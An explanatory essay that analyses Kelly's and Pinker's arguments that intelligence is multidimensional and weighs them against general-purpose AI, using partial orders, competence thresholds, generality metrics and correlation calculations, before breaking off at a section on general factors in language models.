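# Whether "intelligence is multidimensional" conflicts with the existence of general-purpose AI

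## What did Kelly and Pinker claim?

In 2017 and 2018, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, and Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, argued that general intelligence is a myth. Both started from much the same idea, that intelligence is a collection of different abilities and that minds differ in which ones they have and how much of each. They used this idea to argue against the fear that artificial intelligence will soon surpass humans and take over. If intelligence is not one thing, they reasoned, a machine cannot have a superhuman amount of it.

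The psychologist Howard Gardner had defended a version of this idea for human beings since the early 1980s. Since 2018, companies have begun selling general-purpose AI, meaning single systems that competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. Their existence may mean that intelligence has fewer dimensions than Kelly and Pinker thought, or intelligence may have many dimensions and they never ruled out a general-purpose machine. The answer depends on what Kelly and Pinker claimed, and they made several claims at once.

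### Bostrom's line and Bostrom's definition

Kelly and Pinker were both arguing against a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had popularized. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that machines might pass human intelligence quickly and that this could be catastrophic. Kelly (2017) singles out a graph in the book that places minds along one straight line. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn such a line earlier, in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky's everyday version runs from the village idiot to Einstein, while the corrected version places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left and continues to the right.

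Bostrom uses the line to show that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of his book. In a 2015 talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Bostrom described how AI might move along the line. Years of hard work might bring it to the level of a mouse, many more years to that of a chimpanzee, and more again to that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist.

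*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence from page 22 of his book: anything that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition does not mention ranking intelligence along one line. To apply it, one would compare a machine with people at chemistry, chess, negotiation and so on, and see whether the machine wins by a wide margin nearly everywhere, without having to combine the results into one number. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a looser wording that requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains".

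Elsewhere in the same book, though, Bostrom does treat intelligence as one quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which a machine climbs from below the human baseline to parity with one person, then to parity with all of humanity combined. Bostrom even writes an equation for the climb:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the optimization power that people or machines apply to improving it, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. The equation gives the rate of change of *I*, so it treats intelligence as a single variable. Wilks regards the equation as decoration and doubts that Bostrom meant it seriously. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post from December 2018, objects more strongly. It says Bostrom treats intelligence as many abilities on page 22 but as one-dimensional on pages 70 and 76, and accuses him of switching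 between the two as his argument requires. So there was a real single scale for Kelly and Pinker to attack, but the definition of superintelligence does not use it, and someone could reject the graph and keep the definition.

### Kelly's essay of April 2017

Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult*, dated April 25, 2017, appeared in Backchannel, an online magazine within *Wired*. Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover, says that no evidence so far supports any of them, and counters with five "heresies" that he thinks have more evidence.

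| Assumption that Kelly finds behind the fear | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, and exponentially | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| Engineers will build a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Silicon can hold human intelligence | Cost will limit the copying of human thought into other media |
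| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| Exploding superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The rows match less neatly than the layout suggests. The first assumption is about speed, but Kelly answers it with a point about dimensions. He returns to speed only under the fourth heading, where he reports asking many AI experts for evidence of exponential improvement. They told him that nobody had a metric for intelligence and that progress did not look exponential.

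Kelly's argument for the first heresy begins with evolution. He likens Bostrom's line to the ladder on which people once ranked living things, from fish up through reptiles and mammals to humans. He says biologists have a better picture, and reproduces a disk-shaped family tree of life, based on DNA, by David Hillis of the University of Texas. The earliest organisms are at the centre, and every species now alive is on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans have all come through the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so none is more evolved than another. Kelly concludes, "There is no ladder", and he says the same of intelligence.

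That "likewise" is an analogy, since Hillis's disk records descent and time, not what any species can do. Kelly's argument depends more on his next challenge, which is to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, from least to most intelligent. No scientific ranking of this kind exists. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is less capable in other ways. Kelly concedes that all these animals might share some underlying general intelligence, and replies only that no one can measure it. He proposes replacing the single line with a space of many dimensions, each a continuum, and compares minds to symphonies that differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. Minds can still be ranked within each dimension. He says a calculator is already better than people at arithmetic, and Google is better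 at memory.

The second heresy applies this idea to machines. Kelly writes that the human mind is a peculiar product of evolution, in a corner of the space of possible minds rather than at the centre with specialised minds around it. He argues that engineers could build a mind that, like a Swiss army knife, does several things passably but none very well. They could not build one that excels at everything, because every design involves tradeoffs.

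Two of Kelly's heresies have little to do with the number of dimensions. One concerns the material that minds run on. Kelly grants that any universal computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited memory and time, but he objects that no real machine has either, so truly humanlike thought would need something close to human tissue. In the other, he rejects "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that cells metabolise at their own pace and that no level of intelligence would let a mind skip the experiments.

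The full text of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on Kelly's site the Technium, ends more tentatively than it began. "I could be wrong about these claims", he writes, allowing that people might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence or find that intelligence is infinite in all directions. He thinks some kind of AI singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, is possible but highly unlikely. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but is a bad guide to policy in general. He predicts many hundreds of new species of thinking, most of them unlike human thought, and "none that will be general purpose".

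### Pinker's chapter of February 2018

Pinker made his argument in a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science published that spring as *We're told to fear robots*. He finds two fallacies in the fear of AI. One is confusing intelligence with motivation. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that a designed machine need not inherit the lust for dominance that evolution gave primates. This argument does not depend on how many dimensions intelligence has.

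Pinker says the other fallacy is to think of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", a magic elixir that can solve any problem. He describes it instead as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that acquire, or are programmed with, knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. People come equipped to find food, win friends, attract mates and bring up children. Programmers may give computers some of the problems people solve, such as recognising faces, leave out others, and add some that people cannot solve, such as simulating the climate. Each problem requires its own kind of knowledge, which a real mind has to gather from the world one domain at a time. Pinker contrasts such a mind with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates everything else from them.

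Pinker calls the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "barely coherent" and says that, as far as he knows, no one has a project to build it. A year earlier, however, Kelly had described AGI as a commonly stated goal of AI researchers.

Pinker's evidence came from the AI of the 2010s, when systems could drive cars, caption photographs, recognise speech, and beat people at *Jeopardy!*, Go and Atari games. He calls each of them an "idiot savant". A captioning program described a plane about to crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. A game-playing program failed when someone slightly changed the scoring rules. This was a fair description of the period. Wilks judged Watson, the IBM system that won at *Jeopardy!*, to be a set of question-answering techniques from the 1990s that engineers had tuned over a fixed collection of documents. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*,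 a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, criticised Kelly but agreed that AI researchers had mostly built separate solutions to separate problems.

Kelly and Pinker both wrote before broadly capable language models existed. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in June 2017, two months after Kelly's essay. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, four months after Pinker's book.

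Pinker restated the case in more detail a year later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He wrote that the systems of the day worked only on problems that map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, with enormous training sets, a precise and immediate measure of success, an unchanging environment, and no need for "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". Readers can check these limits against later systems. In the sentence that introduces them, Pinker also doubts, in parentheses, that general intelligence is a coherent concept, which no machine could settle until someone defined the concept.

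### Five claims in two texts

Taken apart, the two texts yield five claims. A person can accept any one of them and reject the next.

The *scale claim* is that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly writes, "Intelligence is not a single dimension." He states this as a fact, but his support is mostly that no measure exists, and he admits at the end that one may turn up. Pinker is less guarded. In the Popular Science text he mocks the idea of a potion "that agents possess in different amounts" and calls it nonsensical to ask when an AI will exceed human-level intelligence. He does not object to IQ tests as such. In a later exchange, which the computer scientist Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he set aside the general factor, or g, the statistical variable that captures what people's scores on many different tests have in common.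 Someone who accepts the scale claim will describe a mind by its ability profile, the list of its levels on separate abilities, and will not expect one overall score to replace it.

The *universal-learner claim* is that no system can learn or solve every possible problem well. This is mainly Pinker's claim. He makes it when he denies that anything has "the power to solve any problem", and when he points out that all the data on the internet is finite while "the universe of knowledge is infinite". Kelly comes near it when he calls the human mind "a very, very specific type of intelligence", but he is interested in where human minds lie among possible minds and does not ask what a learner could learn in principle. Pinker shows no doubt about the claim, but neither he nor Kelly offers a proof of it.

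Only Kelly commits himself to the *no-generalist claim*, that no AI will be general-purpose. He states flatly that "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs", and repeats the prediction in his closing forecast, after admitting that he could be wrong. Pinker says that existing programs have "little ability to leap to problems" outside their remit, but grants that they will surely get better. He objects that the term "AGI" hardly describes anything, and if he is right, there is nothing to predict.

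The *specialist claim* is that a general system cannot outperform systems built for one task. Kelly states it directly: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions." He presents this as an engineering maxim that applies to everything "made or born". Pinker never asserts it in 2018. He comes closest when he says that different problems need different knowledge and that a project to build AGI would be "commercially dubious".

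The last claim, the *limit claim*, is that intelligence cannot increase without limit, so unbounded superintelligence is a fantasy. Kelly argues from physics that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so "it stands to reason that reason itself is finite". He also asks, without asserting it, whether the limit might be at or near human intelligence. Pinker firmly rejects the boundless continuum and says that understanding "does not obey Moore's Law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom would accept a version of the claim. In an interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he said that literal omnipotence is far beyond any system people can build and belongs to theology. He added that a machine able to do everything people do, only much faster, would be enough to reshape the world.

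### From "not a single dimension" to "none that will be general purpose"

Kelly moves from one of these claims to another without saying so. In his first heresy, he writes that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so" the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. CITP's reply is that this "is really two claims", which a reader should consider separately. The first is about how minds are made up, and it doesn't settle whether one mind can be smarter than another, which needs its own argument.

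Under the second heading, Kelly writes that if intelligence is a large space of possibilities, then "there is no general purpose state". This is a longer jump, taking him from the scale claim to the no-generalist claim in one sentence. He connects the two with the image of the human mind in its corner. A reader can learn from this image that human minds are unusual among possible minds, but not how many different tasks a mind in that corner, or in any other, can carry out.

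In his paragraph on tradeoffs, Kelly again changes the subject, this time from a machine that does many things to one that does everything best. He starts with the Swiss army knife, then cites the maxim that no design can optimise every dimension, says that specialists are superior, and ends by denying that anyone could build "an intelligence that maximizes all modes of thinking". But he accepts that a machine could do many things, since he says people could invent the Swiss army knife, and his list of minds that might someday exist includes "a general problem-solving mind" without self-awareness. So when he says that none of the minds he forecasts will be general-purpose, he must either mean more than this by the term or be contradicting himself, and he does not say which.

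Pinker moves from criticizing a scale of intelligence to dismissing AGI by defining AGI too narrowly. In one sentence of the Popular Science text, he attributes to the fallacy of the boundless continuum both the question of when AI will exceed human level and the image of an AGI "with God-like omniscience and omnipotence". The question concerns the scale, while the image concerns a universal problem-solver, and he takes the meaning of AGI from the image. AGI is then easy to dismiss, since nobody expects a machine to know everything, but this definition leaves out a machine that merely did a great many human jobs. Pinker's other remarks allow for such a machine. A few lines earlier he defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", without restricting it to any domain, and near the end he quotes with approval a 1965 NASA report that describes man as an "all-purpose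 computer system", a description Kelly would have objected to.

### General-purpose AI, language models and AGI

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "general-purpose", which now has a legal definition. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the term to a model that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" however its provider puts it on the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The article excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Its requirements for competence and range are modest, since the model need not outperform people or specialised software, or be able to do every task. The definition doesn't use an overall score. An AI like the Swiss army knife in Kelly's analogy would meet both requirements if it did its several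 jobs somewhat better than "okay".

From here on, "general-purpose AI" means one system that performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, whether or not it is the best at any of them.

The recitals of the Act, its explanatory preamble, give large generative models as the typical example, and the best known of these are language models. Their developers begin by cutting a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, so that the true token would have had a higher probability. For a text of *T* tokens, x₁ to x_T, the quantity to reduce is

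L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T.

Engineers call the method self-supervision because the right answers come from the text itself. The formula contains nothing about chemistry or French, but the training data includes text about chemistry and text in French, and a network has to learn some of both to predict that text well. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions, reason through a problem in steps before answering, and use tools such as a search engine.

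AGI is a more ambitious and more disputed term than general-purpose AI. It most often means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that describes AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that generality has no essential tie to humans, who are only a convenient point of comparison. The philosopher Susan Schneider reserves the term "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. These standards are all hard to meet, but none requires omniscience. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can achieve many different goals in many different environments, which is a matter of degree along many dimensions. They reject a single scale of intelligence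 as firmly as Kelly does, but they still use the term "general intelligence".

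## Do many dimensions rule out a general-purpose system?

When Kelly writes that a large space of possible intelligences has "no general purpose state", he infers that no system can be general-purpose because intelligences don't all fall on a single scale. One possible counterexample is enough to refute this inference, and it is easy to construct a set of systems that don't all fall on one scale but include a general-purpose one.

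### Three systems and four abilities

Any two heights compare: either one is greater or they are equal. Mathematicians call this a total order, and Bostrom's line assumes that minds have one. Ability profiles have only a partial order, in which some pairs compare and others do not. One system *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. For systems X and Y, with scores x₁ to x_d and y₁ to y_d on *d* abilities:

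X dominates Y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one i

If each of two systems is better than the other at something, neither dominates, and the two are incomparable. For example, Kelly's squirrel is better than a human at remembering where acorns are, and the human is better at nearly everything else.

The definition requires a ranking within each ability, such as writing or mathematics, but no common scale for comparing one ability with another. Kelly accepts rankings of this sort, since he calls each mode of cognition a continuum.

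Here are invented scores, out of 100, for three systems.

| System | Writing | Translation | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 65 | 68 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 98 | 95 |
| C | 62 | 55 | 50 | 58 |

A dominates C, so A scores higher than C under any weighting of the abilities. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights. With equal weights, A leads narrowly, by 68.75 to 67. If mathematics and programming count for 40% each and the other two for 10% each, B leads by 84.7 to 67.4. If writing and translation count for 40% each instead, A scores 70.1 and B drops to 49.3, which is below C. B overtakes A when mathematics and programming together carry more than about 53% of the weight, and the scores don't determine which weights are right.

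Suppose that a score of 60 marks competence on each ability. A passes all four tests, B passes two and C passes one. A is therefore general-purpose relative to this list, and weighting the abilities differently wouldn't change that because the test doesn't use weights. The scale claim is true of these systems but the no-generalist claim is false, so the first does not imply the second. A system is general-purpose if it meets the thresholds for many abilities. Those thresholds can be in different units, such as an error rate for translation and a number of problems solved for mathematics.

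Weights are not the only arbitrary choice in an overall score. Whoever builds the score must also decide how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The generalised mean expresses this decision as an exponent, *p*:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_d^p) / d)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1, M_p is the ordinary average. The larger *p* is, the more high scores count relative to low ones. With all four abilities weighted equally, B beats A by 73.2 to 68.8 at *p* = 2, but at *p* = −1 B scores 53.8, below C's 55.9. As *p* goes towards minus infinity, M_p approaches the system's lowest score, so checking whether M_p reaches 60 becomes the threshold test. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares AI models over a range of aggregation exponents. It treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency" across domains, on the grounds that a severe deficiency in one faculty usually impairs a person's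 overall functioning.

The threshold test involves arbitrary choices of its own. A would fail at mathematics if the bar rose to 66, and it might fail at driving if someone added that to the list. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a sharp line separates general-purpose systems from the rest, but it doesn't support Kelly's argument, because a category with blurred edges can still have members. The category can also come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI agents, describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that rated performance separately from breadth but allowed only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels. The lowest is mastery of a single task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks. The middle level covers several domains that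 draw on different cognitive abilities, and the highest covers everything that human cognition can do.

### Breadth at a given level of difficulty

A low score can mean that a system is narrow, or only that the test was hard. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two hypothetical agents that have the same average score, 0.625, on the same six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But those two tasks contain many hard items. When the items are sorted by difficulty, the second agent is good at easy items of every kind and poor at hard ones, while the first fails easy and hard items alike in one whole domain.

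Their remedy is to measure an agent's success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty *h*. They define its capability as the area under that curve, and its generality as the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none that are harder has a capability of 5 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is only 0.2. These measures don't depend on how other agents perform, unlike the general factor in human test scores, which is a property of a population.

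If two agents are both perfectly general in this sense, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves. Perfectly general agents can therefore be ranked on a single scale, and only gaps in generality prevent such a ranking. Real agents are far from perfectly general, and the result assumes a measure of difficulty that applies to every task. Still, Kelly took the lack of a single scale as a reason to think that generality is impossible, whereas this result implies that complete generality would produce a single scale.

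Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked for signs that generality falls as capability rises, which a believer in strict tradeoffs might expect. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between the two was 0.03, practically zero. Among 48 people completing letter series, it was 0.36, so the more capable were somewhat more general. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, it was negative under one of two measures of difficulty. Two simple programs in the letter-series test did fit Kelly's picture of a specialist, because they solved some hard series built on arithmetic progressions but missed easy series built on other patterns. These results concern breadth within one type of test, which is much narrower than breadth across writing, chemistry and driving.

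### How often does one system win at everything?

By the threshold test, a system can be general-purpose without being better than people. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a 2017 reply to Kelly for CITP that having many dimensions doesn't rule out its being better than people, either. His example is playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better at the job than Felten because they all beat him at each of these skills. "Smarter than humans" could have a clear meaning in the same way, even if intelligence has many components. Felten adds that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it would only have to outperform people.

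A reader replied under the post that people know the component skills of a center fielder, and asked whether anyone understands the components of intelligence equally well. This is a good question because dominance is always relative to a list of skills, and a longer list gives the weaker party more chances to be better at something.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied the same reasoning on April 1, more than three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. It "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It argues that size might mean height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, so "human-level largeness" has no definite meaning, and that any future machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The inference fails because a cargo ship is larger than a person on any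 measure that anyone would care about. But the parody works so well partly because measures of size are correlated, so that heavy things, for example, tend to be bulky. If abilities were uncorrelated, a machine that beat people at one would be no more likely to beat them at another.

The effect of correlation can be calculated. Suppose that scores in some population of systems follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, that every pair of abilities has the same correlation *r*, and that someone draws two systems, X and Y, at random. X's lead over Y on each ability is equally likely to be positive or negative. Split each lead into a part Z that is common to all the abilities and a part peculiar to that ability. The common part accounts for a share *r* of the variance. For a given value of Z, the chance that X is ahead on any one ability is Φ(√(r/(1−r)) · Z), where Φ(x) is the probability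 that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The peculiar parts are independent of one another, so the chance of being ahead on all *d* abilities is that number raised to the power *d*. Averaging over Z gives

P(X beats Y on all d abilities) = E[ Φ(√(r/(1−r)) · Z)^d ]

Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, use this formula for a problem about polynomials and credit it to Steck. At r = 0, Z drops out and the chance is 1/2^d, the same as for tossing *d* heads in a row. At r = 0.5, Φ(Z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance is 1/(d+1). Doubling these figures gives the chance that either system dominates the other.

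| Number of abilities | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2% | 22% |

Kelly's intuition is right at the left of the table, since among systems with many unrelated abilities, one hardly ever beats another at everything. Correlation between abilities makes this much more likely, and the probability then falls more slowly as the list of abilities grows. Pinasco and colleagues show that for large *d* it shrinks roughly as d^(1−1/r), ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas with independent abilities it halves with each one added. How strongly abilities correlate in people and in AI models has to be measured.

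Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that one agent is likely to dominate another only if tasks correlate strongly, and they cite a video-game competition in which different algorithms did best on different games. This is right for agents of similar overall strength, but when agents are as unequal as Felten and a professional ballplayer, a large enough overall advantage outweighs the unevenness across tasks. If an agent's expected lead on each of ten abilities is twice the standard deviation of that lead, it has a 79% chance of winning at all ten, even if its leads are uncorrelated. The AI systems examined in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) had profiles of broadly the same shape at different overall levels, which also favours dominance.

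### Chimpanzees and digits

A machine may not need to exceed people in every relevant dimension to be meaningfully smarter than they are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives Felten's answer that a machine could exceed people in all of them, but considers it stronger than necessary. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it is meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", which survive only because people let them.

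In Russell's example, neither humans nor chimpanzees are better at everything, so neither ranks above the other in a partial order. This makes no practical difference, because some abilities matter far more than others in determining which species controls the other, and the weights for that question are not arbitrary. A comparison of minds can therefore be definite once its purpose is specified.

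Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which nothing can repeat. The first difference Vinding lists is symbolic language. If Vinding is right, the human lead over chimpanzees is a poor guide to how far ahead of people a machine might get. Russell's objection to Kelly still holds, because it uses the chimpanzee only as an example of a mind that is ahead of humans on one dimension and is outmatched by them anyway.

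*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a related argument from the fact that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. The supplement argues that something about human brains explains this difference, and that people can call it "intelligence" before they can define it, much as they could make fire before they understood combustion. This is a good answer to the demand for a metric, but it helps less with the number of dimensions. The "something" could be one capacity or forty, so a person who believes in forty can accept the argument about the prizes.

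### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence but still speak of general intelligence, a combination that Kelly treats as contradictory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone sorting all of cognition into types of task, weighting the types, measuring a system on each and combining the results, perhaps with a formula that penalizes serious incompetence. The system might score 3.56 on this Model X, but there would always be a similarly plausible Model Y that gave a very different score. They doubt that anything unified underlies such scores, since judging shapes in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles both take intelligence but may have little else in common.

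Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the idea of breadth, the range of goals and environments in which a system can succeed. No finite being could succeed at every goal in every environment. Humans do badly in the deep sea, in interstellar space and at detecting electric fields in water. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel still say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The same reasoning puts A above C in the invented table, since nobody has to choose a way of scoring when every reasonable one gives the same answer. They place chatbots between chess programs and humans in breadth, and add that the comparison with humans depends on how one divides up domains and tasks.

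They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Familiarity means similarity to humans in both behaviour and the mechanism that produces it. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and an AI is stranger than either because it shares no evolutionary history or bodily needs with humans. Its strengths and weaknesses will therefore form patterns that people do not expect, so one absurd mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, is weak evidence against a system's general intelligence. Humans make mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions. A high score on an IQ test is equally weak evidence that a system is generally intelligent.

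Chilson and Schwitzgebel would resist the competence threshold as a definition, since they see no sharp break between narrow and general. Like Kelly, they expect people to keep outperforming AI at some things as long as its architecture differs from the brain's, even if it becomes extremely proficient across a wide range. A different architecture is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven. But whether its weakest abilities will fall below human level also depends on how capable it is overall, which architecture alone does not determine.

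### Superpowers and the general-purpose computer

Pinker's objection is more fundamental than Kelly's because he doubts that the abilities on such a list share any cause that engineers could increase. He developed it in 2022 in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, his second exchange with Aaronson about whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea.

Pinker compares superintelligence to "superpower". Anyone can define superpower as flight, superhuman strength, X-ray vision, cold breath and so on, and would recognise Superman, but that doesn't mean there is a physiology called superpower, or that large enough doses of anabolic steroids would produce it because steroids increase speed and strength. People will build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology, but the word "superpower" explains none of them. Pinker argues that superintelligence is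 likewise a projection of the imagination that matches no single phenomenon.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had confused whether superintelligence is a coherent idea with whether anyone can build it. Aaronson calls an idea coherent if people could recognise an instance of it. By this test, a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though physically impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. If Pinker grants that people would recognise a superintelligence when they saw one, he has conceded that the idea is coherent, leaving only the question of whether anyone can build one. Pinker rejected the test, saying that someone could just as well claim to know what a square circle would look like.

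Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what could be gained by putting "all those wildly different abilities" into one machine, as if a single superpower lay behind them. The list is as miscellaneous as Superman's powers, yet a computer can do everything on it with one mechanism, a processor that follows stored instructions.

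Pinker had also warned Aaronson against forecasting from imagination without regard to costs and benefits. His example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which were physically possible but very difficult to build and of doubtful benefit. He wrote that driving has a simple goal and just three degrees of freedom in its output, yet years of heavy investment had not solved it, and what progress there was had come from engineering aimed specifically at driving. Replicating everything people do would multiply that difficulty across every task, he argued, and he asked what economic reason there could be to duplicate a whole human. Aaronson thought that much of this came down to timescale, and returned to the nineteenth-century sceptic. If the sceptic had warned engineers at the start of a century's work that even one of the computer's tasks would be very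 hard, the advice would have been sound, but it would not have proved that the eventual device made no sense.

Aaronson's example of the computer more than suffices to show that a general-purpose system is a coherent idea, because it proves that very different abilities can share a mechanism that isn't apparent from a list of them. It doesn't prove that chemistry, conversation and driving share one, so it can't support a forecast. Pinker's analogy is also limited, because it is about how powers are explained. A machine that used a separate technology for each power would still have all of them.

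### What remains of Kelly's argument

Kelly can still claim that intelligence does not fall on a single scale, and that claim supports a useful warning. Anyone who says that an AI is smarter than people should say which abilities they mean and how much each one counts, unless the AI is better at all of them. The warning applies equally to believers in superintelligence. If Kelly's claim is right, passing humans at mathematics does not by itself put a machine ahead at anything else, and there is no single scale along which AI could move quickly from the village idiot to Einstein and beyond. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each side is better at something.

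In the same essay, Kelly makes a more modest forecast that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better." He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines taken together can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything physical. This forecast is much easier to defend than the claim that general-purpose AI is ruled out, because a long list of weakly related abilities makes it likely. It is also compatible with an AI that does most human work, and even with superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority only in virtually all domains.

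To show that no system can be general-purpose, Kelly would have to rely on tradeoffs, but his maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension is too weak to establish this. Suppose that limited resources cap the total of a system's four scores in the invented table at 280. No system could then score 100 on everything, and a system at the cap could gain a point in one ability only by losing a point in another. But competence at all four takes only 240 points, and A manages it with 275. The tradeoff would rule out a general-purpose system only if the cap were below 240, and Kelly gives no reason to think that real limits are so tight. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that limited resources can even favour breadth. If all problems are equally likely and harder ones take more resources to solve, an agent does best by covering the easy problems of every kind before attempting the hard ones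 of any kind. They also note that some real-world tasks are more common and better rewarded than others, which creates pressure to specialise.

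## Can AI models be ranked on one scale?

Kelly supports the scale claim mainly by pointing out that nobody has a measure of intelligence. Psychologists have had a candidate measure for humans since 1904, and since about 2023 researchers have been applying the same method to language models. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each person or model and a column for each test, and calculate how much of the variation a single number per row could reproduce. If one number per row could reproduce nearly all of the variation, ranking the models on one scale would lose little information.

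### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. For example, people with above-average vocabularies also tend to be better at spatial puzzles and at remembering digits. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between every pair of tests the *positive manifold*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

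People's scores on different mental tests did not have to correlate positively. If everyone had the same total ability and differed only in how they divided it among five tests, anyone who gained on one test would have to lose on the others. If the tests also varied equally, they would correlate at −0.25 on average. The positive correlations that researchers observe, known as the positive manifold, are therefore an empirical finding about people, and they count against the strictest kind of tradeoff between abilities.

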